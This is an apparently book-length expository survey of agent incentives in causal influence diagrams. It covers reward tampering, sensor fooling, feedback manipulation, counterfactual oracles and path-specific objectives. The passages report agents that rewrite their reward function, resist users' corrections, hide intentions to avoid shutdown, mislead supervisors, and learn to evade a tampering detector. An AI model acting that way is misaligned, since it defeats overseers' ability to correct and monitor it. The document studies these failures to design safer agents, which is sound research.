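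| Value of information | The agent would do better if it knew $X$ when deciding | $X$ is not a descendant of $D$, and is d-connected to a utility node downstream of $D$, given $D$ and the other observations | Activity, step count |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision under some change to $X$ | The minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to $D$ | Activity, step count |
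| Value of control | The agent would do better if it also chose how $X$ behaves | The minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node | Activity, step count, fitness |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision's effect on $X$ matters to the utility that optimal policies obtain | The diagram has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node | Fitness |

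## When does an agent gain from tampering with its own reward?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps and receives a number, the *reward*, at each step. Its objective is to maximize its total reward.

Something has to compute that number. In a real system it is usually a program, the *reward function*, running on a computer that the agent might be able to reach. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the reward function as a separate node, so that the arrows show whether the agent would gain from changing it. In a diagram with three time steps, the nodes for the second step are:

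| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| State $S_2$ | Chance | $S_1$ and $A_1$ |
| Reward function $\Theta_2$ | Chance | $\Theta_1$, $S_1$ and $A_1$ |
| Reward $R_2$ | Utility | $S_2$ and $\Theta_2$ |
| Action $A_2$ | Decision | $S_2$ and $\Theta_2$ |

The third step repeats the pattern, and the agent maximises $R_1+R_2+R_3$.

The tests in the previous sections apply to a single decision, so Everitt and Hutter analyze each action separately. An action has a *tampering incentive* on a variable if a directed path runs from the action through the variable to a reward without passing through another of the agent's own actions. This is the instrumental control incentive from the previous section, except that it excludes paths through a later action, because those provide only better information, which is usually harmless.

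Tampering differs from *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without changing it. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points from the same targets instead of finishing the race. The remedies in this section are for tampering, and most do not help with gaming.

### Changing the reward function

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two tiles on the grid hold the parameters of the reward function, and each parameter flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent steps on its tile:

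$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

At the start, the diamond parameter is $+1$ and the rock parameter is $-1$. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks within reach. An honest agent can earn 1 per step by delivering the diamond. An agent that first steps on the rock tile can deliver everything and earn 4. The path behind this incentive is

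$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2,$$

and the user would like the agent to earn its reward through $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$ instead.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a short proof that a reward-maximising agent will rewire its reward whenever it can, provided that the rewired reward is higher than every genuine one. Rewiring yields that higher reward at every later step, which no other plan can match. The proof needs this condition because an agent that already earned the maximum reward without tampering would have nothing to gain from it. Everitt and Hutter make the same exception.

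*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to an agent that could tamper only in the future. People who discovered the tampering would shut the agent down, so it would do better to preserve itself, hide its intentions and wait until nobody could stop it. This is an extreme case because it assumes an agent that plans far ahead and cares only about the reward signal. In experiments, current language models have rewritten their own reward function, at rates below 1% according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). A later section covers such measurements.

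Tampering can ruin an agent's performance long before it is dangerous. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), small agents learned a grid task with an extra reward that they generated internally. All 20 training runs solved the task, but only 4 of 20 did when the agents also had a free action that reset this internal reward. At the end of training, agents with the reset action typically used it more than 45 times an episode.

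### Judging plans by the current reward function

A designer could try to protect the reward function from tampering, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that any safeguard would stop a sufficiently capable agent. They look for objectives that give the agent no reason to tamper. The first, which they credit to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-rewriting programs, is *current-reward-function optimisation*. At step $t$, the agent predicts the future states each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. It maximises the sum of $R(S_k;\Theta_t)$ over future steps $k$, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of $R(S_k;\Theta_k)$.

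In the example, if the agent flipped the rock parameter and delivered everything, the goal area would contain one diamond and three rocks. The flipped function would score this at 4, but the current function scores it at $1-3=-2$, so the agent delivers only the diamond.

In the diagram for $A_1$, this replaces the arrows $\Theta_2\to R_2$ and $\Theta_3\to R_3$ with $\Theta_1\to R_2$ and $\Theta_1\to R_3$. The agent cannot influence $\Theta_1$ because it is already fixed when the agent acts.

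The agent must be able to query the reward function about states it has only imagined. An agent that learns to predict reward from experience isn't protected, even though it also plans with a model. If it wanders over the rock tile a few times, an accurate model will predict high reward for doing so, and the agent will start to do it on purpose.

This result also depends on the diagram having no arrow from the reward function to later states of the environment. If other agents could read this agent's reward function and treated it differently as a result, the diagram would need that arrow, and the agent might gain from changing its function. For example, it might get a better deal from a trading partner by becoming the kind of agent that keeps its promises.

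### Why an agent may resist a new reward function

The arrow $\Theta_2\to A_2$ is still there, because the agent will choose its second action according to whatever reward function it has by then. This leaves the path

$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3,$$

with $R_3$ scored by the original function $\Theta_1$. The path does run through one of the agent's own actions, but Everitt and Hutter treat $A_2$ as the action of a different agent, since it may serve a different objective. The incentive is therefore one of control, and what the agent gains from is keeping its reward function as it is.

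Suppose the user decides that rocks are useful and walks over to flip the rock parameter. The agent would then deliver everything, which its current function scores at $-2$ per step, instead of only the diamond, which scores 1. An agent that foresees this would gain 3 per step by keeping the user away from the tile. The same incentive would make it guard the tile against accidents and intruders, which is useful, but it has no reason to make an exception for the user. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents in general have an incentive to preserve their goals, and this path in the diagram represents that incentive.

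Everitt and Hutter call this agent *TI-aware*, where TI stands for time inconsistency. Their alternative, a *TI-unaware* agent, plans as if all its later actions would serve its current reward function. In the diagram of this agent's assumptions, the second action always serves $\Theta_1$, so the link $\Theta_2\to A_2$ carries no useful information. Without that link, no path leads from $\Theta_2$ to any reward the agent considers when choosing $A_1$, so the agent has no incentive to change its reward function or to stop the user from changing it.

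This works only because the agent's planning assumption is false. The later actions really will follow the new function, so the analyst needs one diagram for the world and another for what the agent assumes. The agent also gives up three things:

- It doesn't protect its reward function. If the shortest route crosses the rock tile, it walks across, and afterwards it starts collecting rocks.
- It has no reason to repair the channel through which the user corrects it.
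- It has no reason to avoid steps that are hard to undo. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. It may predict that the user will want no more than a million diamonds and will then try to change its reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current function rewards diamonds.

A designer could penalize each of these in the reward function, but Everitt and Hutter leave open whether anyone can write such penalties reliably for a complex environment.

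The kind of agent a designer gets may depend on details of the training algorithm. Everitt and Hutter cite work by Orseau and Armstrong suggesting that Q-learning, which evaluates an action as if the best-looking action will follow it, tends towards TI-unawareness. SARSA, a closely related algorithm that evaluates an action using the one the agent actually takes next, tends towards TI-awareness.

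*The Veto Variable* (2026) returns to a 2016 result on self-modification with the same three cases. An agent that judges the future by its current utility function can safely modify itself, meaning that it will not spoil its own goal. One that judges by its future utility function is dangerous, and one that ignores the effects of modification may damage itself through indifference. The paper points out that the first kind of agent still has an incentive to modify a human's power to override it if that power stands in the way of its goal.

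### Influencing the people who give feedback

For most real tasks, nobody can write down a good reward function in advance. In *online reward modelling*, the user instead gives feedback while the agent works, for example by comparing pairs of behaviours. A reward model turns all the feedback so far into a reward function. This lets the user correct the agent when it starts gaming the reward. But, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns, the user's feedback also becomes a target for the agent's optimisation.

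Write $D_t$ for the feedback at step $t$, which depends on the user's real preferences $\Theta_*$ and on the state. The troublesome path is

$$A_1\to S_2\to D_2\to R_2.$$

In one of Everitt and Hutter's invented examples, a robot has a button on its head for training its reward model, and it learns to press it by banging its head against a wall. In another, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, and then asks which the user would prefer.

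In a small worked example, the user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. An expert always reports the user's real preference, while a fool always says "rocks". The agent always succeeds when it tries to collect a rock, but only a quarter of the time when it tries to collect a diamond. It gets a reward of 1 whenever what it has just collected matches the latest feedback. It begins with the expert, who says that the user wants diamonds, and then has two actions.

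If the agent tries for a diamond both times, it expects a reward of $0.25+0.25=0.5$. If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, it is certain to get a reward of 1. An ordinary agent therefore asks the fool, and the user gets a rock they didn't want.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and ignores future changes to it, scores the rock at 0 and goes for diamonds. Judging plans this way deletes the arrow $D_2\to R_2$ from the diagram of what the agent assumes. The TI-aware version is much worse here than it was with a fixed reward function, because the feedback is supposed to keep changing the function. Everitt and Hutter describe a variant in which the expert and the fool both chase the agent to tell it things, and the TI-aware agent runs from both. It adopts the view of whichever one catches it first, and from then on runs only from the other.

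The TI-unaware agent neither avoids anyone nor looks for the expert. It learns what the user wants only if it happens to meet the expert on its way, so the designer has to make honest feedback much more likely to reach it than misleading feedback.

### Feedback designs that the agent cannot steer

The agent would have a reason to seek out the expert if its reward depended on what the user really wants. *Uninfluenceable reward modelling* replaces the arrows from feedback to reward with arrows from the user's preferences $\Theta_*$ to every reward. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ and can only estimate it from the feedback using Bayes' rule, so it may never find out how much reward it has earned.

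The remaining paths from feedback to reward pass through the agent's own later actions, as in $D_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3$. The agent therefore gains from feedback only by making it more informative, and it cannot plan to push its own estimate in a convenient direction. For any policy $\pi$, the estimate that it expects to have after seeing all the states $S$ and feedback $D$ is the one it has now:

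$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid S,D)\mid\pi\big]=P(\Theta_*=\theta).$$

An agent that hasn't yet asked anyone might think the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. It knows that the fool says "rocks" whatever the truth is, so visiting the fool would leave the probability of diamonds at one half. Visiting the expert would move it to 0 or 1, with equal probability. The average would still be one half, but the agent would learn what to collect. It therefore has a reason to visit the expert and to keep the user able to give feedback. It also has some reason to put off steps that are hard to undo, since it may learn more about what the user wants.

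All of this depends on the agent having the right model of how feedback arises from preferences. The designer has to supply that model, because the agent never sees $\Theta_*$ to compare with the feedback and so cannot learn the model from its data. If the designer gives the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent will average their answers. The equation above still holds within the agent's mistaken model, so the agent isn't steering its estimate on purpose, but it can become confident of something false and disregard further feedback. Everitt and Hutter cite a case Carey constructed where such an inference goes badly wrong. They suggest keeping the model of feedback open to correction and making the agent TI-unaware of changes to that model, so that the agent at least doesn't resist the correction.

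Their other proposal, *counterfactual reward modelling*, places fewer demands on that model. The designer picks a policy known to be safe, such as one trained to modest competence in a simulation. The agent uses everything it has learned to predict what feedback the user *would have* given if the agent had followed the safe policy, and its rewards depend on that predicted feedback. On the diagram, arrows from the hypothetical feedback replace those from the actual feedback. If the safe policy never goes near the fool, nothing the fool tells the agent can raise the agent's reward.

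The agent still gains from making the real feedback informative, since it needs evidence to predict the hypothetical feedback. An ordinary reward model can use the hypothetical feedback as it is, because nobody has tampered with it. But the designer needs a safe policy and an agent that can reason accurately about events that never happened. Everitt and Hutter think the computation would be about as demanding as in the full Bayesian version.

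### Fooling the sensors

Even a reward function that nobody can alter has to get its information from somewhere. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only the nine tiles on and around the agent. By visiting a special tile, the agent can stick a picture of a diamond over one of the nine. If it covers all nine in this way and then walks to the goal area, every goal tile in view appears to hold a diamond, which earns the agent the most fake reward possible. Write $O_t$ for the camera's view and $\Theta^O_t$ for whatever determines how the view depends on the state. The path is

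$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

This has happened in practice. In an experiment that Everitt and Hutter cite, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand so that it only looked to the people judging it as if it was holding the object.

If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has slightly less incentive to tamper with it, because an agent that covers the lens can't see where it is going. On the grid, it does best to memorise the route to the goal area before covering the lens. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent loses nothing by covering it completely.

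Hibbard's remedy, proposed in 2012, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the state. An agent that has covered its camera with pictures of diamonds still needs to know where the real diamonds are, and its reward now depends on that knowledge. In the diagram, the arrow $S_2\to R_2$ replaces $O_2\to R_2$. Observations now affect reward only through the agent's actions, so the agent gains from making them clearer but not from making the state look better than it is.

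Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent rewarded for its beliefs need not have an incentive to edit its own memory so that it believes the goal area is full, because it picks its action using its *present* beliefs about the future. It predicts that collecting diamonds will put diamonds in the goal area and that editing its memory will not, so it collects diamonds. A design that rewarded the agent for what it would believe *later* would bring back the incentive to edit its memory.

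Policies trained inside a learned model of the world often find plans that score well only because the model is wrong, which seems to count against this answer. Everitt and Hutter reply that their claim covers the whole system, the policy and the world model together. The part that searches for a policy may well have an incentive to exploit the part that predicts. They expect this to be a milder failure, since an agent that fools itself usually becomes ineffective.

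A more practical difficulty is finding the agent's beliefs. Its internal representation may be unintelligible to humans and may change as the agent learns, and the reward has to depend on its belief about real diamonds, not about pictures of them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which treats a falsified report and a hidden observation as small cases of input tampering and removes the incentive through training, has a similar gap. Its guarantee holds only if the system's decisions depend on its input through a correct description of who is involved and what they need. A language model would first have to extract that description from the text it receives.

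### Decoupled approval

These remedies are theoretical changes to an agent's objective. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a related remedy on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, which they describe as the first empirical study of tampering incentives in that setting.

In this approach, agents learn from *approval*. At each step, a supervisor scores an action for its overall desirability, including its long-term effects, and the agent tries to maximize only the current step's score. Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because an action can still corrupt its own score. The agent therefore draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score. This *decoupling* separates the action that can tamper with the score from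 the action being scored.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor is giving. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent does each half of the time, the extra 10 is equally likely to be added to the score for a question about working or one about tampering. The average score is $1+5=6$ for working and $0+5=5$ for tampering, so the agent learns to work.

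The general proof has the same structure. Let $k$ be the action in question, $\delta(s,k)$ its true score in state $s$, and $c$ the corruption that the action actually taken adds. For one of their two algorithms, the average update to the policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

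Because the two actions are independent, the last term splits into a product whose second factor is always zero. The agent therefore learns, on average, exactly as it would from untampered scores.

Uesato and colleagues ran their experiments in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback the agent receives. The agent can change this feedback by pushing the blocks or picking them up. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

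| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary agent trained on feedback it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

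The last row gives the rate at which an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain, and the better decoupled agent matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning appeared with approval alone, partly because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, which gave these agents an unusually good supervisor. The fairer comparison is between approval with and without decoupling, where tampering fell from 26% to 12% and from 18% to 6%. Each figure averages only two training runs, but for these agents the runs differed by less than 3%.

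A tampering detector can fail when an agent is trained against it. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Objections and later designs

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues concede that this is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only of questions about themselves. An example is a message that persuades the supervisor that persuasive messages are good. They suspect that the method still works if such actions are rare enough, and note that REALab breaks the assumption, but they have no proof. Some assumption of this kind is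 unavoidable. They point out that an earlier model of corrupted rewards, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, implies that no agent can learn the task if corruption can take any form.

Uesato and colleagues also raise a difficulty for influence diagrams. A diagram needs a utility node, but a real system comes as code, and it is not always clear what the code maximises. Their Q-learning agent needs a correction for how often it asks about each action. Without it, the agent received the same kind of feedback but tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, and in theory it can settle on a policy of tampering. A diagram of the feedback alone would not distinguish the two versions. Uesato and colleagues regard diagrams and analysis of the algorithm as complementary, because researchers can use diagrams to find designs and then study the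 algorithm to check that the code has the objective in the diagram.

Later work has kept approval and often dropped the decoupling. *MONA*, the method from the previous section that also optimises one step at a time, leaves the agent with an incentive to win approval for its current action by misleading the supervisor. In *MONA*'s test grid, an ordinary agent learns to block the camera that monitors it and then score twice, but the MONA agent does not. If the approval depends on how the agent's actions actually turn out, the incentive to set up a later trick returns. A MONA agent will also miss good strategies that its supervisor doesn't understand, and the method's developers do not recommend it for today's systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the hand-built approval in this grid with two trained models, one that predicts whether behaviour is intended and one that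 predicts whether it is a hack. The reward is the difference between their predictions, so a single action that fools either model could still increase it.

A system can still influence its feedback after its incentive to do so has been removed. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes language models whose outputs steer their own training from human feedback towards unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand. The models don't need to know they are being trained. This can happen when the unwanted trait tends to appear in the better-written answers, so people who choose those answers also reinforce the trait. The path from the system's outputs to the feedback is the same as in reward tampering, but the system isn't using it to get more reward, so a test for incentives would not find the problem.

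## How can a designer remove an incentive to influence people or events?

An instrumental control incentive needs a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, so a designer can remove the incentive by breaking the path. Breaking it before the variable removes the agent's ability to influence the variable, while breaking it after the variable leaves that ability in place but removes the gain from using it. The designer can also leave the path intact and penalise the agent whenever the variable moves away from some baseline.

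With the recommender that provokes its users, the designer can't stop posts from affecting readers' opinions, so that half of the path has to stay. But the designer does decide how the system's score depends on those opinions. With a system that only answers questions, the designer can change either half of the path, and one proposal alternates between them.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Suppose a system's only output is an answer, and its reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider what happens when somebody asks such a system for the price of a stock one week from now. People who hear the answer trade on it, and their trades move the price, so the diagram contains the path

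answer → world state → reward.

The system may therefore gain from changing the world to match its answer. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy, and the system then receives the full reward for its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, provide an example with numbers, in which a system predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, a company makes some profit $p$. If the prediction $o$ is public, it influences investors and consumers, and the company makes $0.7p+0.6o$ instead. Take a company with $p=6$. A public prediction of 6 would be wrong, because the company would then make 7.8. A system rewarded for accuracy would do best with the one prediction that makes itself true:

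$$o = 0.7\times 6+0.6\,o \quad\Rightarrow\quad o=10.5.$$

This answer is exactly right, and it has raised the company's profit by 75%.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*. (An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that can act only by answering questions.) A biased coin decides what happens to each answer:

- Usually, people read the answer, and the system gets a reward of 0 whether it was right or wrong.
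- Occasionally, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic grader waits for the true outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the system for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.

Write $F$ for the quantity in question, $E$ for an erasure, and $I_E$ for a variable that is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. One example is the negative squared error, $-(F-o)^2$. Since only erased answers can earn anything, the best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads it. For the company above, that is 6.

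Each side of the coin removes a different arrow from the diagram. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at 0, so no arrow leads from the world state to the reward. When the grader scores the answer, nobody has seen it, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world state. As Everitt and colleagues put it, whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability. But the system must not be able to predict the coin. If it knew that people would read a particular answer, every answer would earn the same 0, and it would have no reason to give a useful one.

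*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same idea in a single diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads the answer, so no path leads from the actual world to the reward.

### What the coin costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on the 26 companies. Its error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on public answers did not, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that then made 7.8. Under the profit formula, even a perfectly trained oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on its public answers. The design is therefore less accurate on precisely the questions whose answers affect the outcome.

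For some questions this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that become self-negating prophecies. They need a forecast of what will happen if nobody is warned so that they can prevent it. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so people don't have to throw away any real answers.

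The original design has other costs:

- The grader has to be able to check the answer. Someone who asks whether a medical treatment will work must actually test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the prediction.
- The system learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs a hundred questions for each piece of feedback.
- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to another oracle. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

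### Objections to the oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their design safe and useful. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that explains the design in machine-learning terms, calls this claim "wrong or misleading". The post agrees that the random erasures have a benefit: any question may become a training example, and the choice happens only after the system has answered, so the system cannot face one kind of question in training and another in use. But the post also lists dangers that remain. For example, the system might predict that a hostile party will one day control its reward signal, and give answers that please that party.

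Commenters on the post add that several groups might each build an oracle for the same market. When one group erases its oracle's answer, the other oracles' answers are still public. Each oracle learns in a world that the others have influenced, and together they could drift back towards manipulative predictions. The groups would have to coordinate their erasures to prevent this.

In another discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant objects that the design only replaces the need for people who resist manipulation with the need for a grader that resists tampering. The participant adds that people can't inspect what happens during an erasure because they have agreed not to look. Another worry is that people still read most of the answers, so the system could produce a harmful message by accident early in training, when it is more or less guessing. The reply is that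 a random guess is very unlikely to be a message that manipulates people, and the reward doesn't favour such messages. This reply seems right for a system whose objective covers only its current answer. A system whose objective also covered the success of later copies of itself could still gain by persuading its readers to release it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". People read the answer and reward the system for accuracy, so a prediction can still be self-fulfilling, but a one-word answer is unlikely to manipulate anyone. Designers can easily defeat this restriction by accident. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit answer. If two oracles each supply half of the answer and nobody can grade one half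 without the other, they may earn more reward by jointly composing a dangerous message.

A participant in the second discussion suggests doing without the coin. The designer would first collect data on how random answers affect the world, then train the system to maximise only the *direct* effect of its answer on its score. This effect is calculated as if the world had developed as it would have without an answer.

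### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea into a general method for what they call *delicate* variables, which are hard to write a good objective for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political views are an example, because a designer who wanted to reward a recommender for giving its users the right views would first have to decide which views are right. The obstacle may instead be that the law forbids an agent to influence a market price deliberately, or that an agent can rewrite the reward function that was supposed to punish it.

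A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate variable. To calculate it for a variable $Z$:

1. Choose a default action $\bar d$, such as showing a neutral post.
2. Predict how $Z$ would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. For each action the agent could take, calculate the utility that would follow if $Z$ developed as predicted in step 2 and everything else responded to the action.
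4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest result.

In the notation of the earlier sections, the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\bar d}}]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}\,]$. The new objective is the nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, so a designer can use the same calculation to detect the incentive and to remove it. The agent now optimises as if the diagram had no arrows from its actions to $Z$.

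For the recommender from the earlier section, the default can be the neutral post, which leaves the user calm. With opinion held at calm, a neutral post scores 0.30 and a provocative one 0.25, so the system chooses the neutral post. The real click rate falls from 0.50 to 0.30 because the system loses all the clicks it got by agitating people.

The method removes the incentive to influence the user's opinion whatever the default is, but how well the system behaves depends on the default. If the designer had taken the provocative post as the default, perhaps because the existing system already shows it, the calculation would hold the user's opinion at agitated. A neutral post would then score 0.40 and a provocative one 0.50, so the system would go on provoking people. It would still have no instrumental control incentive on opinion, because its choice of post cannot change the opinion used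 in the calculation.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to supply the predicted values of $Z$. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designer trusts. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how $Z$ usually changes by itself, or hold $Z$ at its present value. In all three cases, the prediction must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive comes back.

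Several earlier remedies are special cases, including current-reward-function optimisation and counterfactual reward modelling from the previous section. Another is a redesign that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, which rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. They warn that this model has to predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them. One way to do this is to train it on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post.

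### Two experiments

The first test by Farquhar and colleagues is a simple world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable.

An ordinary agent barges and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stayed in place, blocking the short way, so barging gains nothing. The agent takes the long way instead, for a reward of 1.

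Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, it took the short way because the path was clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, against −1 for the ordinary agent. The path-specific agent therefore responds to changes in the delicate variable but doesn't try to cause them.

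The other experiment is closer to a real system. A population of neural networks recommends articles of 10 types to users of 10 types. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and they also grow more interested in whatever they see. From time to time, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score to hold users' preferences at a baseline. They treated loyalty as an ordinary variable, because winning it through good service is legitimate.

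Across 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Simulating a trusted policy worked slightly better than the methods that need less computation. An older method, which moves the networks to different users at each step, looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate and increased the drift.

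But preferences still drifted under the new objectives, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. In this world, people come to like what they see, so an accurate recommender that shows them more of what they already like will narrow their tastes even if it has no incentive to.

### Estimating what would have happened

A designer who wants to hold a user's opinion at its default value has to know what that value would have been and how the user would have behaved with it. The system's logs lack this information, but an experiment can supply it for a single step.

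When a post's effects unfold over several steps, experiments aren't enough to score it. Suppose today's post affects how loyal a user is, and loyalty affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. Scoring the post requires tomorrow's clicks from a user with the loyalty that the post produced, and tomorrow's opinions from the same user with the loyalty that the default post would have produced. No experiment can put one person in both conditions. In a simulation, the designer can run the same user twice with the same random inputs. Outside a simulation, the score depends on assumptions that data cannot fully check.

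A poor estimate does not restore the incentive, because the agent still can't influence the value used in the calculation. However, the agent then optimises for an inaccurate model of the user.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn such counterfactuals from ordinary interaction data. They trained a model on lists of items a recommender had shown and the items users had picked. The model estimates each user's preferences at every step and can simulate how they would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed. To approximate how preferences would change naturally, Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that shows random items.

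They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave a far-sighted recommender an incentive to push users towards those preferences. One recommender maximised only engagement. The other was also rewarded for items that would suit the users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows how well the items users chose under each recommender matched the three sets of preferences when both recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users.

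| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender changed its users so much that their earlier selves would have got nothing from what they later chose. A version that optimized only for the next choice shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

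In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate its recommender on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the sum of the three scores, measured on the true simulated users, was 15.52 with the extra terms and 3.36 without. The learned model's estimate of the second figure was 7.17, more than twice the true value. Its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the error favoured the manipulative one, and a company would have no true figure to check it against. The method also requires an assumption about how people choose items given their preferences. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong assumption did little harm, though they tested this only in simulation.

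### When side effects do the damage

A path-specific objective makes an agent indifferent to a variable. This is enough only if the variable can withstand an agent that is trying neither to change it nor to protect it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a variable *stable*. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

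Otherwise, the recommender can still change users' opinions without an incentive to do so. Suppose calm users click on provocative posts at a rate of 0.35 instead of 0.25. With opinion held at calm, the provocative post then beats the neutral one, by 0.35 to 0.30. The system shows it because calm people find it more interesting, and every user ends up agitated as before. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar case, in which the content that best fits someone's current world view also happens to radicalise them.

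One harmful example, such as the random recommendations above, is enough to show that a variable isn't stable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a reasonable assumption for things a designer can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. The assumption seems doubtful for political preferences when a recommender supplies much of what a person reads.

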